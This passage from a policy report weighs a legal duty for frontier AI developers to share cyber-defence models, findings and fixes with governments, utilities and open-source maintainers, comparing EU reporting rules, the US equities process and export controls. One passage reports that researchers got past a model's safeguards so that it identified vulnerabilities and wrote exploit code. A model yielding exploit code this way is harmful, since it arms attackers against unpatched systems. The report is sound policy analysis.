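| 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the exploitation | The manufacturer, the product, a title, and the countries where the product is available, if known |
| 72 hours after it learns of the exploitation | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what the manufacturer has done, and what users can do |
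| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | A full description, the severity and impact, details of the remedy, and who the attacker is, if known |

A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to give governments a full description until users have some way to protect themselves. China's rules have no such delay.

The report goes to ENISA and to the national incident response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base. That team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available, which could mean all 27 member states. The team also gives market regulators the information they need to enforce the law.

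The first version of the platform works only in English and requires manufacturers to fill in a web form for each event. Open-source stewards, the organisations that support free software projects, don't have to report until December 2027. ENISA has until September 2028 to publish its first report on trends, so official evidence about the results may be slow to arrive.

### What the experts asked for and what they got

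In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Trend Micro and Citizen Lab signed an open letter against the reporting duty, according to EFF, a digital rights group that joined them. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) gives the text. The signatories objected that dozens of agencies would share a live list of software with unrepaired flaws. They feared that governments might use the list for spying, that intruders might steal it, and that manufacturers would become less willing to accept researchers' reports if each one set off a wave of notices to governments.

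The letter acknowledges that the draft did not demand full technical details, but argues that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists. AI has made this argument much stronger, since a 24-hour warning to the EU contains about as much information as the tip that Chainguard says led it to the PHP flaw. However, at least one attacker already knows about any flaw that qualifies for such a warning, so keeping the flaw secret protects users less than the letter implies.

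The experts got some of what they asked for. They wanted good-faith research exempted, and the final definition does this by requiring a malicious actor. They also wanted manufacturers to report only after a fix was public. The law doesn't go that far, but it lets manufacturers wait until then to give the full description.

The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024), which governs the platform, does not explicitly ban using the reports for intelligence or attack. It requires strict security and need-to-know sharing for flaws without a remedy, which limits who sees a report but not how recipients may use it.

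The national team that first receives a report may also delay forwarding it, for example while coordinated disclosure is under way or when a fix is due shortly. The European Commission later set out the permitted grounds in *Delegated Regulation 2026/881* (2026). One, according to the guide cyberresilienceact.eu, is that another country's team cannot guarantee to keep the information secure. The regulation does not oblige the first team to delay, so a manufacturer can ask for a delay but can't insist on one.

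In rarer cases, ENISA gets only an outline of the 72-hour report. One ground for this is that spreading the details would harm a member state's "essential interests". There may be good reasons for such a clause, but it could also help a government keep a flaw secret so that its own agencies can use it. This is harder to do because the government can't use the clause unless the manufacturer invokes it, and because ENISA can recommend, though not order, that the national team release the full report.

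### How the United States decides what to keep

Since 2010 the US government has had a Vulnerabilities Equities Process for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day that one of its agencies knows about or keep it for spying, policing or military use. The current rules, set out in *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favour disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw.

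An agency submits the flaw with a recommendation. The National Security Agency (NSA), which acts as secretariat, tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to respond. If they disagree, they get seven business days to discuss it. A review board from ten departments and agencies then decides, by vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. The government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days of a decision to disclose. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision every year.

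The NSA is supposed to be a neutral secretariat, but it also uses security flaws to spy. The board includes agencies with defensive duties, such as the Department of Homeland Security, but nobody from outside government.

There is very little public evidence about the results. Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, says the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 29 new submissions and 10 that the board had kept in earlier years. The 90% figure can't be checked from the report because it doesn't say how many flaws the board reviewed. If the 29 were 90% of the new submissions, the board kept about three, but if they were half, it kept 29.

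The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* also requires the report to include the number of disclosed flaws known to have been patched. The ODNI replied that intelligence agencies don't collect that information, so there is no official figure for even this basic measure of whether disclosure helped defenders.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that agencies can exempt flaws from the board's review if they buy them under a non-disclosure agreement or receive them from a foreign government under certain terms. Only the duty to report to Congress is law. The rest of the process is policy, which a president can change. Agencies may also fail to follow it. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and it did so internally.

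Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the coming AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities demands changes to the process. The board normally meets once a month and couldn't debate thousands of flaws one by one.

Annual reviews may also be too slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government keeps 20 flaws and others have a 5% chance of finding each one within a year. On average, others would find one flaw before the next review. If AI raised the chance to 50%, they would find ten. Keeping flaws would be more dangerous for the public and less useful to the agencies, since vendors would repair many of them. But an agency with a strong model could easily find new flaws to replace those it lost, so it might disclose more and still have plenty to use.

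Under the process, a flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, so it doesn't go to the board. If an AI developer tells the maintainer first, the agencies have nothing to vote on, but they might vote to keep the flaw secret if the government hears first. A law that requires sharing should therefore never let a report to the government delay or replace the report to the maintainer.

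### Intelligence agencies and restricted models

The NSA reportedly uses Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the agency had the model, but it was unclear how the agency was using it. In June the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, reported that the uses included offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic staff were working inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relays that account.

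Reports differ on how far the offensive work had gone. Tom's Hardware says the agency is using Mythos for offensive operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency first ran the model on its own systems, then started testing Microsoft's for vulnerabilities, and has now "begun exploring" offensive operations. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) says the engineers' role in live missions is unclear. The Next Web adds that the model could be used against networks in China and Iran.

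Several of these articles repeat the Financial Times, so together they are not independent confirmation. It is reasonable to believe that the NSA has the model and has at least looked at using it for attack, but the articles do not establish that the agency has used it to break into a particular target. This is hard to judge from outside because, as the Microsoft tests show, the same search could lead to a repair or an exploit.

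The sequence matters for a duty to share, even if the details turn out to be wrong, because an agency that starts by scanning its own network can move on to attack with the same model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that, under a US executive order from June, the government also gets voluntary access to some models before any other trusted partner. The threshold for choosing those models is classified, so outsiders can't tell which models the government sees first.

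### Whether sharing still helps defence

Governments that carry out cyberattacks can still help defenders. They may know which flaws foreign spies are using, and they can warn many organisations at once. According to the US policy, exploiting a flaw is sometimes the only way to discover a serious intrusion. This may well be true, but the public can't check how often it happens.

Cary and Del Rosso doubt that compulsory reports to the US government would help much. They argue that the government lacks both the authority and the ability to defend private networks, and that it would have had little time to act because companies patched flaws in about nine days in 2018 and 2019. The argument about time is weaker now, at least for open-source software, where thousands of reported flaws have waited months for a repair. Officials would have time to find engineers and money for those projects, but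 hackers in the same government would have just as long to use the flaws.

The Gold Eagle programme, a US government clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, faces similar doubts. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts think the government has promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. This benefit would depend more on good advice than on agencies holding the details of unpatched flaws.

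A government can also leak information about software flaws. WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017, both used an exploit that had leaked from the NSA. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) uses them as examples of the conflicting interests that arise when a government exploits flaws. Even a government with no hacking unit could leak a list of flaws, so this risk doesn't depend on bad intentions.

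Whether sharing helps therefore depends largely on what the government receives:

| What the government receives | Value for defence | Value for attack |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a flaw nobody has exploited | Low, unless the government can help with the repair | High |
| An outline of a flaw already under attack | High, because it can warn operators | Moderate, because some attackers already have it |
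| A tested fix or temporary protection | High, if operators install it | Moderate at first, then falling as operators install it |
| The model itself | High for an agency with skilled staff | High, and the agency can find flaws that nobody reported |

### What this means for a duty to share

A developer's report should go to a civilian body whose job is defence, but China's experience shows that this isn't enough. Its industry ministry is civilian, but the law required it to pass on the reports it received. "Civilian" also needs a definition, since some national cyber agencies belong to intelligence services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

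The law should therefore also limit what governments do with the reports they receive. A good starting point is the 2023 letter's proposed ban on using or sharing reports for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes. The law should name any other bodies that may see a report and apply the same ban to them. It should also override secrecy agreements and national security exceptions that would let an agency avoid the ban. But a ban is hard to enforce inside a secret agency, and the American figures show how little the public may learn about compliance.

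It is safer not to give the government the most dangerous information. The developer could report an unexploited flaw only to the maintainer at first, then tell the government once a fix is available. A Chinese-style duty to report within two days could have put Anthropic's whole backlog of unpatched open-source flaws in one government database.

If a developer waits for a fix before telling the government about a flaw, the government can't offer help in the meantime. The developer could partly address this by telling officials how many reports a project has waiting and what help it needs, without describing the flaws. If no fix is likely soon, it could share a temporary protection, such as a rule that blocks the attack. The US process already allows agencies to share such protections with chosen organisations without disclosing the flaw.

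Flaws that attackers are already exploiting need a different rule, since waiting for a fix would leave operators without a warning. The EU's staged reports are a reasonable model, with a short outline first and the full details after a fix exists.

These limits on reports would not restrain an agency that has the model itself. If a duty gave a government early access for defence, the terms should let it use the model only on systems it runs or has permission to test, and require it to report any flaws it finds to whoever can fix them. A government that also wanted the model for attack would need a separate agreement, so that a law meant to protect water utilities did not also equip the government's hackers.

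## Choosing who receives access, and in what form

A duty to share should specify who qualifies and what each kind of recipient gets, because most small utilities and volunteer projects would gain little from a login to a powerful model.

### Matching the model to the defender

*Asymmetry by Design*, which Ee and Kraprayoon helped write almost a year before Glasswing, offers developers three approaches to differential access. Developers would give fewer people access to more dangerous models.

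| Approach | Suitable models | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk | Anyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Criminals can use the model too |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Vetting is slow, and poorer defenders may fall behind |
| Deny by default | Highest risk | A few trusted defenders | An "offensive overhang" |

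An offensive overhang builds up when attackers may soon have a capability that most defenders have never been able to use or prepare for. Some defenders therefore get access even under the strictest approach.

A developer starts by measuring what the model can do, using a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-funded state). The model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one task and 5 at another is rated 5. The developer then sets a goal, picks defenders who can achieve it and chooses one of the three approaches. Finally, it works out the policies and then the technical controls.

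The goal of sharing a model needs to be specific, because one like "reducing security flaws in open-source software" could justify giving it to almost anybody. If the aim is to keep flaws out of new code, the people writing that code should get the model, but security researchers may be a better choice for removing flaws from old code.

*Asymmetry by Design* sorts defenders by how much depends on them and how well they could use the model. "Keystone defenders", such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and national cyber agencies, score high on both. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as power and water companies, are vital but lack staff and expertise. Both groups get priority. "Force multipliers", such as independent researchers and universities, come next because they are skilled but less critical. This third group would be among the first to lose access if models became much more dangerous.

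This scheme reserves advanced access for defenders with decent security, a clean regulatory record, a way to monitor use of the model and a history of resolving incidents. Many critical organisations with immature security would fail these criteria, although they are supposed to be a top priority. The proposed solution is to help them through their equipment makers and security contractors. That is probably right, but a law that copied the scheme could give a water utility's contractor a right to access without giving the utility itself any rights.

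### Five questions for a public process

Aspen Digital published a proposal by four Comcast employees who argue that developers shouldn't choose recipients privately. They want a public process, modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, that answers five questions:

- **Who is eligible?** They suggest organisations whose disruption would harm security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology is well placed to reveal important flaws.
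- **What must participants do?** They should keep the model secure, test in a structured way and share lessons promptly.
- **In what order do they get access?** They should join in phases, so that repairs can keep up with discoveries.
- **Who brings everyone together?** Existing American bodies, such as the councils for each infrastructure sector, could do it.
- **Who defines the rules?** The proposal asks for clear terms on use, misuse and penalties, but doesn't say who should write them.

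Comcast could well qualify under these criteria, and the proposal describes heavy regulation as unnecessary. Publishing the criteria would still take little effort, and it would let a rejected utility see why it had failed. But none of the five questions covers what recipients should get, so a regime could answer all of them and still send a long list of unverified flaws to a project with one part-time volunteer.

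### Ranking by reach or by consequence

Ee and Kraprayoon describe two ways of deciding who gets access first. One is to rank defenders by reach, which favours cloud companies and security providers because improving their tools helps all their customers at once. The other is to rank them by the consequences of a successful attack, which are most damaging in water, power and hospitals.

Choosing recipients by how many customers they reach leaves out companies whose products have few customers but control dangerous equipment. Corman (2026), who founded a project to protect water utilities, told Congress in May that Glasswing included no maker of industrial control systems. Anthropic added power, water and hardware organisations the next month, which may have closed some of the gap.

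Choosing recipients by consequence misses shared components that nobody thinks of as infrastructure. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of LiteLLM, a software package that many AI agent tools rely on, which attackers altered to steal passwords and keys. It wouldn't appear on a list of vital services. To be useful, such a list also has to be narrower than the official American definition of critical infrastructure, which includes shopping malls. Ee and Kraprayoon would concentrate on energy, water, transport and communications. They would also consider recovery time, since a well-protected grid may be back within hours while a damaged water plant could take days.

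A regulator could combine the two rankings by estimating how much damage each recipient's access would prevent. The numbers below are invented.

| Recipient | Systems it protects | Cut in each system's yearly chance of attack | Damage per attack | Chance it uses access well | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 50,000 | 0.01 points | $200,000 | 90% | $0.9m |
| Water utility | 1 | 2 points | $50m | 10% | $0.1m |
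| Maker of pump controllers | 400 | 0.1 points | $50m | 60% | $12m |

The controller maker ranks far above the others, although it has few customers and supplies no water. A ranking by customer numbers would put the cloud provider first, and a list of essential services might omit the controller maker. The utility's figure is low mostly because it lacks staff. If an engineer raised its chance of using the access well to 60%, its saving would rise to $0.6 million.

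### What each kind of recipient can use

The next table gives the best form of help for each recipient and the main ways each form can fail.

| Recipient | The model | A managed service | Confirmed findings | Tested fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National cyber agency | **Best for its own networks**, but fails without skilled staff | Lets outsiders see sensitive systems | Help it warn others, but it can't repair their software | It can pass them on but often can't make anyone install them |
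| Small utility | Nobody has time to run it | **Usually best**, but fails if the help ends or intruders reach the provider | Often only the supplier can act on them | Stay uninstalled if the plant can't stop |
| Volunteer maintainer | Adds searching and checking to the workload | Outsiders may misjudge what matters to the project | Suit quick teams but add to other teams' backlogs | **Usually best**, but fail if nobody has time to review them |

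### Government agencies

A national agency with skilled staff can use a model directly. The UK's AI Security Institute used frontier models to confirm mistakes in the settings of its own cloud systems at fairly low cost, according to another Aspen Digital paper. But the institute specialises in AI, and an ordinary ministry might struggle to do the same. A town's IT department is more like a small utility and would probably do better with a managed service.

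Outside its own networks, an agency mostly advises other people. *Asymmetry by Design* therefore suggests giving national response teams models that are good at detecting attacks, and giving software developers and researchers models that find flaws. This would also give less offensive capability to governments that hack, though their use of it would still need limits.

Aspen Digital wants the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to publish a catalogue of useful models and tools, with worked examples and training. It warns that giving models to people who can't check the results "delivers noise without signal". It also points out that organisations now have to plan for losing a hosted model, because a developer or a government can withdraw it. An agency that relies on a hosted model should keep an open-weight model ready as a backup.

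### Utilities

A tool that lists a utility's equipment and spots unsafe connections may prevent more attacks than one that finds new software flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* reviews five attacks on critical infrastructure and identifies insecure settings as the main problem in all of them. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, for example, the company's remote access system didn't require a second proof of identity.

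Even a correct finding may be of little use. In a 2026 blog post, Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes a meeting with a huge American power company whose scanner had found an old copy of curl's software library with known flaws. The company asked curl to update it. Stenberg had to refuse because another application had installed the file, and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Although a fix had been published, the company still had to work out whose application it was.

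Free help doesn't solve the staffing problem either. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a two-year pilot that offered American water utilities free basic training and an optional free coach. The institute hoped for up to 200 utilities, but 113 expressed interest, 72 began the course and 43 finished it. The course was supposed to take six weeks, but most participants needed much longer. When asked what might stop them from acting on the training, participants most often named a lack of security staff (one described being "the only employee"), followed by a lack of money.

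The course covered passwords, updates and suspicious emails, and supervising a frontier model is much harder. Only 38% of interested utilities finished the course, so a duty that gave utilities a login and some credits would probably reach even fewer. More than half of the utilities recruited through water associations finished, compared with a third of the others. A developer would therefore do better to work through an association that utilities already trust than to advertise its own programme.

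Texas is testing more practical help. Project Watershed 250, which began on 31 August, offers utilities security assessments, hands-on repairs and new defensive tools, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* reports that a dozen companies appeared at the launch. They included Google Cloud and Dragos, an industrial security specialist, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

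The six-month pilot should end around the end of February 2027, and it's too early to know whether it works. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems. Nationally, 90% of the sector consists of utilities serving fewer than 3,300 people, according to FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026). The pilot's organisers should report how many of these small utilities took part and how many weaknesses those utilities fixed, since helping a few large cities would be much easier.

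A managed service can also fail after a good start, because settings change and new equipment arrives. A utility that had an expert for six months may be exposed again a year later. In testimony to Congress, Tisdale (2026) proposed that the government fund travelling cyber advisers for rural water systems and AI tools built for small utilities. Travelling technicians already visit such utilities for other problems, so an adviser programme seems more likely to last than a volunteer pilot. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise recommends giving utilities and open-source projects money and technical expertise along with the tools.

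### Open-source maintainers

Maintainers' complaints changed during 2026. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that AI-written reports without specific details were flooding projects. Soon afterwards, good reports largely replaced the bad ones at curl, but they took even more work to handle. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described the same thing, according to etn.se's *New problem*.

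By May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how Stenberg spends almost every working day on them. He checks each claim and judges its importance. If the flaw is real, he writes a patch, works out when it appeared, writes a public notice and discusses all of this with the reporter and curl's security team. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. When asked what would help, he said he wanted companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but that it was a little late for this to help in the short term because "we already have work up to our ears".

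The curl maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency followed, though Stenberg accepts that it's too soon to know whether attackers benefited. He kept supporting paying customers during the break, but no new companies signed up. By October, curl had 22 vulnerabilities to announce in a single release, compared with the record of 12 set in May.

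Requiring developers to send every finding immediately would have made this worse. Recipients should be able to limit or pause reports, except for those about flaws that attackers are already using.

Through OpenAI's Patch the Planet, security engineers from Trail of Bits spend a week helping each project's maintainers. In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed changes, 37 of which maintainers had accepted, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some projects need less help. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours of getting the reports.

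The running totals in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* cover 72 codebases:

| Stage | Issues | Share of those reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Fix written | 679 | 33% |
| Fix accepted | 472 | 23% |
| Still waiting for a fix | 1,376 | 67% |

Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the available fixes. By contrast, only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November had a known patch. Patch the Planet had some advantage in this comparison, because its projects applied to take part and its issues may include ordinary bugs. Still, the results suggest that maintainers will accept good fixes when someone writes them. A week of expert help isn't enough, however, since two thirds of the issues still had no fix.

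Outsiders most often go wrong in judging which findings matter. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said other AI-generated reports were usually right about the bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model, meaning what the software promises to protect against. Curl had the same experience. It confirmed only one of seven reports in one April week, and several recent reports had described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). Trail of Bits found that written security guidance from the cryptography project PyCA greatly reduced false alarms. Paying maintainers to write such guidance once could save them from explaining the same thing to hundreds of reporters.

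A tested fix can still break something else, so the maintainer has to review it. The maintainer also has to look after the code once outside engineers leave. Grants that pay maintainers directly avoid this problem, and they could go through Alpha-Omega, one of the open-source security efforts that Anthropic funds. Before choosing between grants and visiting engineers, a regulator should ask Alpha-Omega for the same figures that Trail of Bits publishes, along with the cost of each accepted fix.

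### What one utility and one library would cost

This example uses Anthropic's April price for Glasswing, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Everything else is an assumption. The utility has 40 devices, and the model reads their settings and the results of network scans. The library has 200,000 lines of code, or about 2 million tokens, and the model searches all of it 100 times. Contractors and maintainers cost $150 an hour, and the utility's operator costs $40.

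| | Small water utility | Software library |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 20 million | 200 million |
| Output tokens | 1 million | 10 million |
| **Cost of tokens** | **$625** | **$6,250** |
| Setting up the search | 24 hours | 10 hours |
| Checking the results | 16 hours (32 results) | 40 hours (40 reports) |
| Correcting real problems | 45 hours (15 problems) | 40 hours (10 flaws) |
| Operator's help, or final review and release | 20 hours | 20 hours |
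| **Cost of staff time** | **$13,550** | **$16,500** |
| **Total** | **$14,175** | **$22,750** |

Free tokens would cover about 4% of the utility's costs and 27% of the library's. The example leaves out new equipment, which could easily cost the utility more than everything else combined. If the searches used ten times as many tokens, staff time would still make up about two thirds of the utility's costs, but tokens would make up almost 80% of the library's. Free access therefore helps a project that needs a very deep search much more than it helps a utility.

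The form of help also determines how much of the work the maintainer has to do. Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week for security:

| What the library's maintainer gets | Maintainer's work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 110 hours | 22 weeks |
| Unchecked findings | 100 hours | 20 weeks |
| Confirmed findings | 60 hours | 12 weeks |
| Tested fixes | 20 hours | 4 weeks |

With a 90-day head start, a volunteer maintainer given the model would still be working on the flaws two months after attackers got it. If the maintainer received confirmed findings instead, users would have about a week to install the fixes before attackers got the model. With tested fixes, they would have about two months. Somebody else has to do the 90 hours of work that the maintainer avoids. Specialists may need less time, since Trail of Bits has written roughly nine fixes per codebase and plans only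 one engineer-week for each project.

### Vetting and the risk of each extra recipient

Vetting should be strictest for whoever gets the model. A utility that receives a published fix needs no vetting, because the fix is already public. Someone who receives confirmed findings should have to prove that they control the code, which a maintainer could do by posting an agreed phrase in the project's official repository. This would also work for maintainers who use a pseudonym. Only those who want the model itself should have to meet requirements like the ones in *Asymmetry by Design*. One of those requirements, a history of resolving incidents, seems a poor test for a small organisation that has never had an incident.

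Developers can better decide when to stop admitting recipients by comparing each new recipient's benefit with the harm that recipient might cause. The total risk is a poor guide because, with enough recipients, a leak somewhere is almost certain.

Suppose an intruder who gets into a recipient's account does $2 million of damage before the developer notices and shuts the intruder out. If the water utility in the ranking example has a 1 in 200 chance each year of letting an intruder in, giving it access adds an expected $10,000 of harm a year. That is less than the $100,000 it would save, so it should get access. If its security were so weak that the chance was 1 in 10, the expected harm would be $200,000 and it shouldn't get access.

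That utility could still get help through a contractor. If one contractor serves 50 utilities, the developer has one account to watch instead of 50, and the contractor can probably protect that account better than the utilities could protect theirs. But an intruder who breaks into the contractor may reach all 50 utilities, so the contractor should keep its access to each client separate and face stricter checks than a utility would.

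The developer can't take back a leaked list of unrepaired flaws, so that should still go only to the people who can repair them.

### Requests from other countries

The United States has selfish reasons to include foreign defenders. A factory or water plant in Ohio may run on controllers from Siemens, a German company, so a law that served only domestic recipients would leave some domestic systems exposed. Ee and Kraprayoon note that many important parts of the world's digital infrastructure lie outside the United States. They also warn that allies need engineers and adapted tools as well as model access and credits.

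Allied agencies could qualify on the same terms as domestic ones, including the same limits on use of the model. *Asymmetry by Design* would also consider an applicant's location and ties to hostile countries. Those criteria are reasonable for access to the model, but they would be bad reasons to withhold a fix, since a computer in an unfriendly country can also spread an attack.

Poorer countries would benefit most quickly from fixes to widely used software, which cost nothing to copy and require no vetting, though their utilities may still need help installing them. Free access to the model could be worth relatively more in countries with skilled engineers than in the United States. If the library's maintainers earned $20 an hour instead of $150, staff time would cost $2,200 and tokens would make up 74% of the total. A developer could therefore offer credits to software projects in those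 countries and pay a regional response team to help the utilities.

Some governments would use a powerful model to spy on their critics. In those countries, a developer could share findings and fixes directly with hospitals, software projects or a trusted regional organisation, without giving the government the model. Foreign recipients have even more reason than domestic agencies to keep an open-weight model as a backup, because nobody in another country can switch it off.

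## Choosing the legal form of a duty

As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to oblige frontier developers to share models, findings or fixes with outside defenders. Existing rules mostly require them to test their models, report incidents and guard against theft. A government that wants a duty to share would have to create it, by statute or by other means.

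### What existing laws cover

The main American measures on frontier models come from states: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, builds on what the company sees as their common ground. Under it, developers would evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, hire outside auditors each year, report critical incidents, and protect whistleblowers and unreleased model weights. None of these duties would require developers to share defensive capabilities with defenders such as water utilities.

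The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models. A separate EU duty requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws in their own products. The UK has mostly relied on agreements that let its AI Security Institute test models.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for many of the organisations that a duty to share would serve. These are public bodies at every level of government and operators of critical infrastructure, including local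 utilities, small banks and rural hospitals. Where appropriate, the access should include "covered frontier models", the order's term for models whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold.

This provision binds CISA and leaves Anthropic and OpenAI free to decline. CISA could "facilitate access" by buying it for utilities, or perhaps by publishing a list of vendors. The order depends on available funding and creates no enforceable right, so a rural hospital that got nothing could not sue under it.

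Under another section, on developers, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. A voluntary framework lets a developer ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The section cannot be used to create mandatory licensing.

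The government's 30 days could use up part of the defenders' head start. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it to everyone on 30 May, 90 days later. If the government takes its full 30 days first, the trusted partners have only 60. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days, which would have left the partners in this example with no time. Both groups could start on 1 March instead, though officials may reasonably want to test a dangerous model before hundreds of organisations can use it.

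Just Security points out that the government and a developer could also restrict a covered model to trusted partners indefinitely. That would suit the partners, but everyone else would depend on whatever fixes the partners chose to share.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, had still not seen it published by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing with foreign governments. A utility would struggle to apply for early access without seeing the criteria.

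### When the government restricts the same model

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both.

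Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 ten days after the president told CISA to help them get models like it.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If so, the controls kept little from attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

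Some American defenders got Mythos 5 back before others. On 26 June the government approved access for some US organisations, which DW describes as a small group of cybersecurity firms. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic was still working with officials to extend Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

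If Anthropic had already had a duty to share, it could not have obeyed both that duty and the controls on 12 June. Limiting the duty to American recipients wouldn't have solved this, because an American utility may employ foreign engineers. Anthropic would have had to verify each user's nationality or break one of the two laws. The controls applied to the models, so it could presumably still have sent maintainers any findings it already had. A duty that covers findings and fixes as well as models is therefore easier to comply with when a government restricts a model.

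OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The partners therefore got at least 12 days' head start without a law requiring it, but no published rule determined which defenders received it.

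The Center for American Progress calls the two episodes and the secret framework a licensing system in all but name, which seems a fair description of how they look to developers. A developer's safest response is probably to share with few recipients and clear each one with officials, which would leave small utilities and foreign maintainers among the last to get access.

### Bills, blueprints and an accord

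None of the measures below would clearly oblige a developer to share with defenders.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds or would bind | What it offers defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | CISA's help with access; possible selection as a trusted partner |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced 21 September | Department of Homeland Security | Access and technical help that the department buys |
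| Senate draft on catastrophic risk | Under negotiation in mid-September | Developers of the most advanced models | Safer models, but no reported right to access |
| September accord | Agreed 29 September | Nobody in law | Internal reviews and outside audits of AI companies |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Proposal | Developers, on testing, auditing and reporting | Public investment in cyber defence |
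| OpenAI's October blueprint | Proposal | Developers, hosts, deployers and users, on securing their own systems | A call to put advanced AI in defenders' hands |

The AI Cyber Defense Act, H.R. 10519, would do the most for small defenders. Representative Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) introduced it with bipartisan support after attacks on water systems. It would set up a CISA pilot that gives infrastructure operators government-bought AI and technical help to find and fix vulnerabilities. Nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would get priority (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). The bill would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031, but Congress would have to provide the money separately, and the administration has cut CISA's funding.

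The utility in the earlier cost example needed $14,175 for one round of scanning, checking and correction, almost all of it for staff. At that price, even the full $100 million would pay for about 7,000 utilities to do this once over the life of the pilot, which is fewer than the number of public water systems in Texas. If the department spent the money only on tokens, it could cover about 160,000 utilities, but most of them would have nobody to act on the results.

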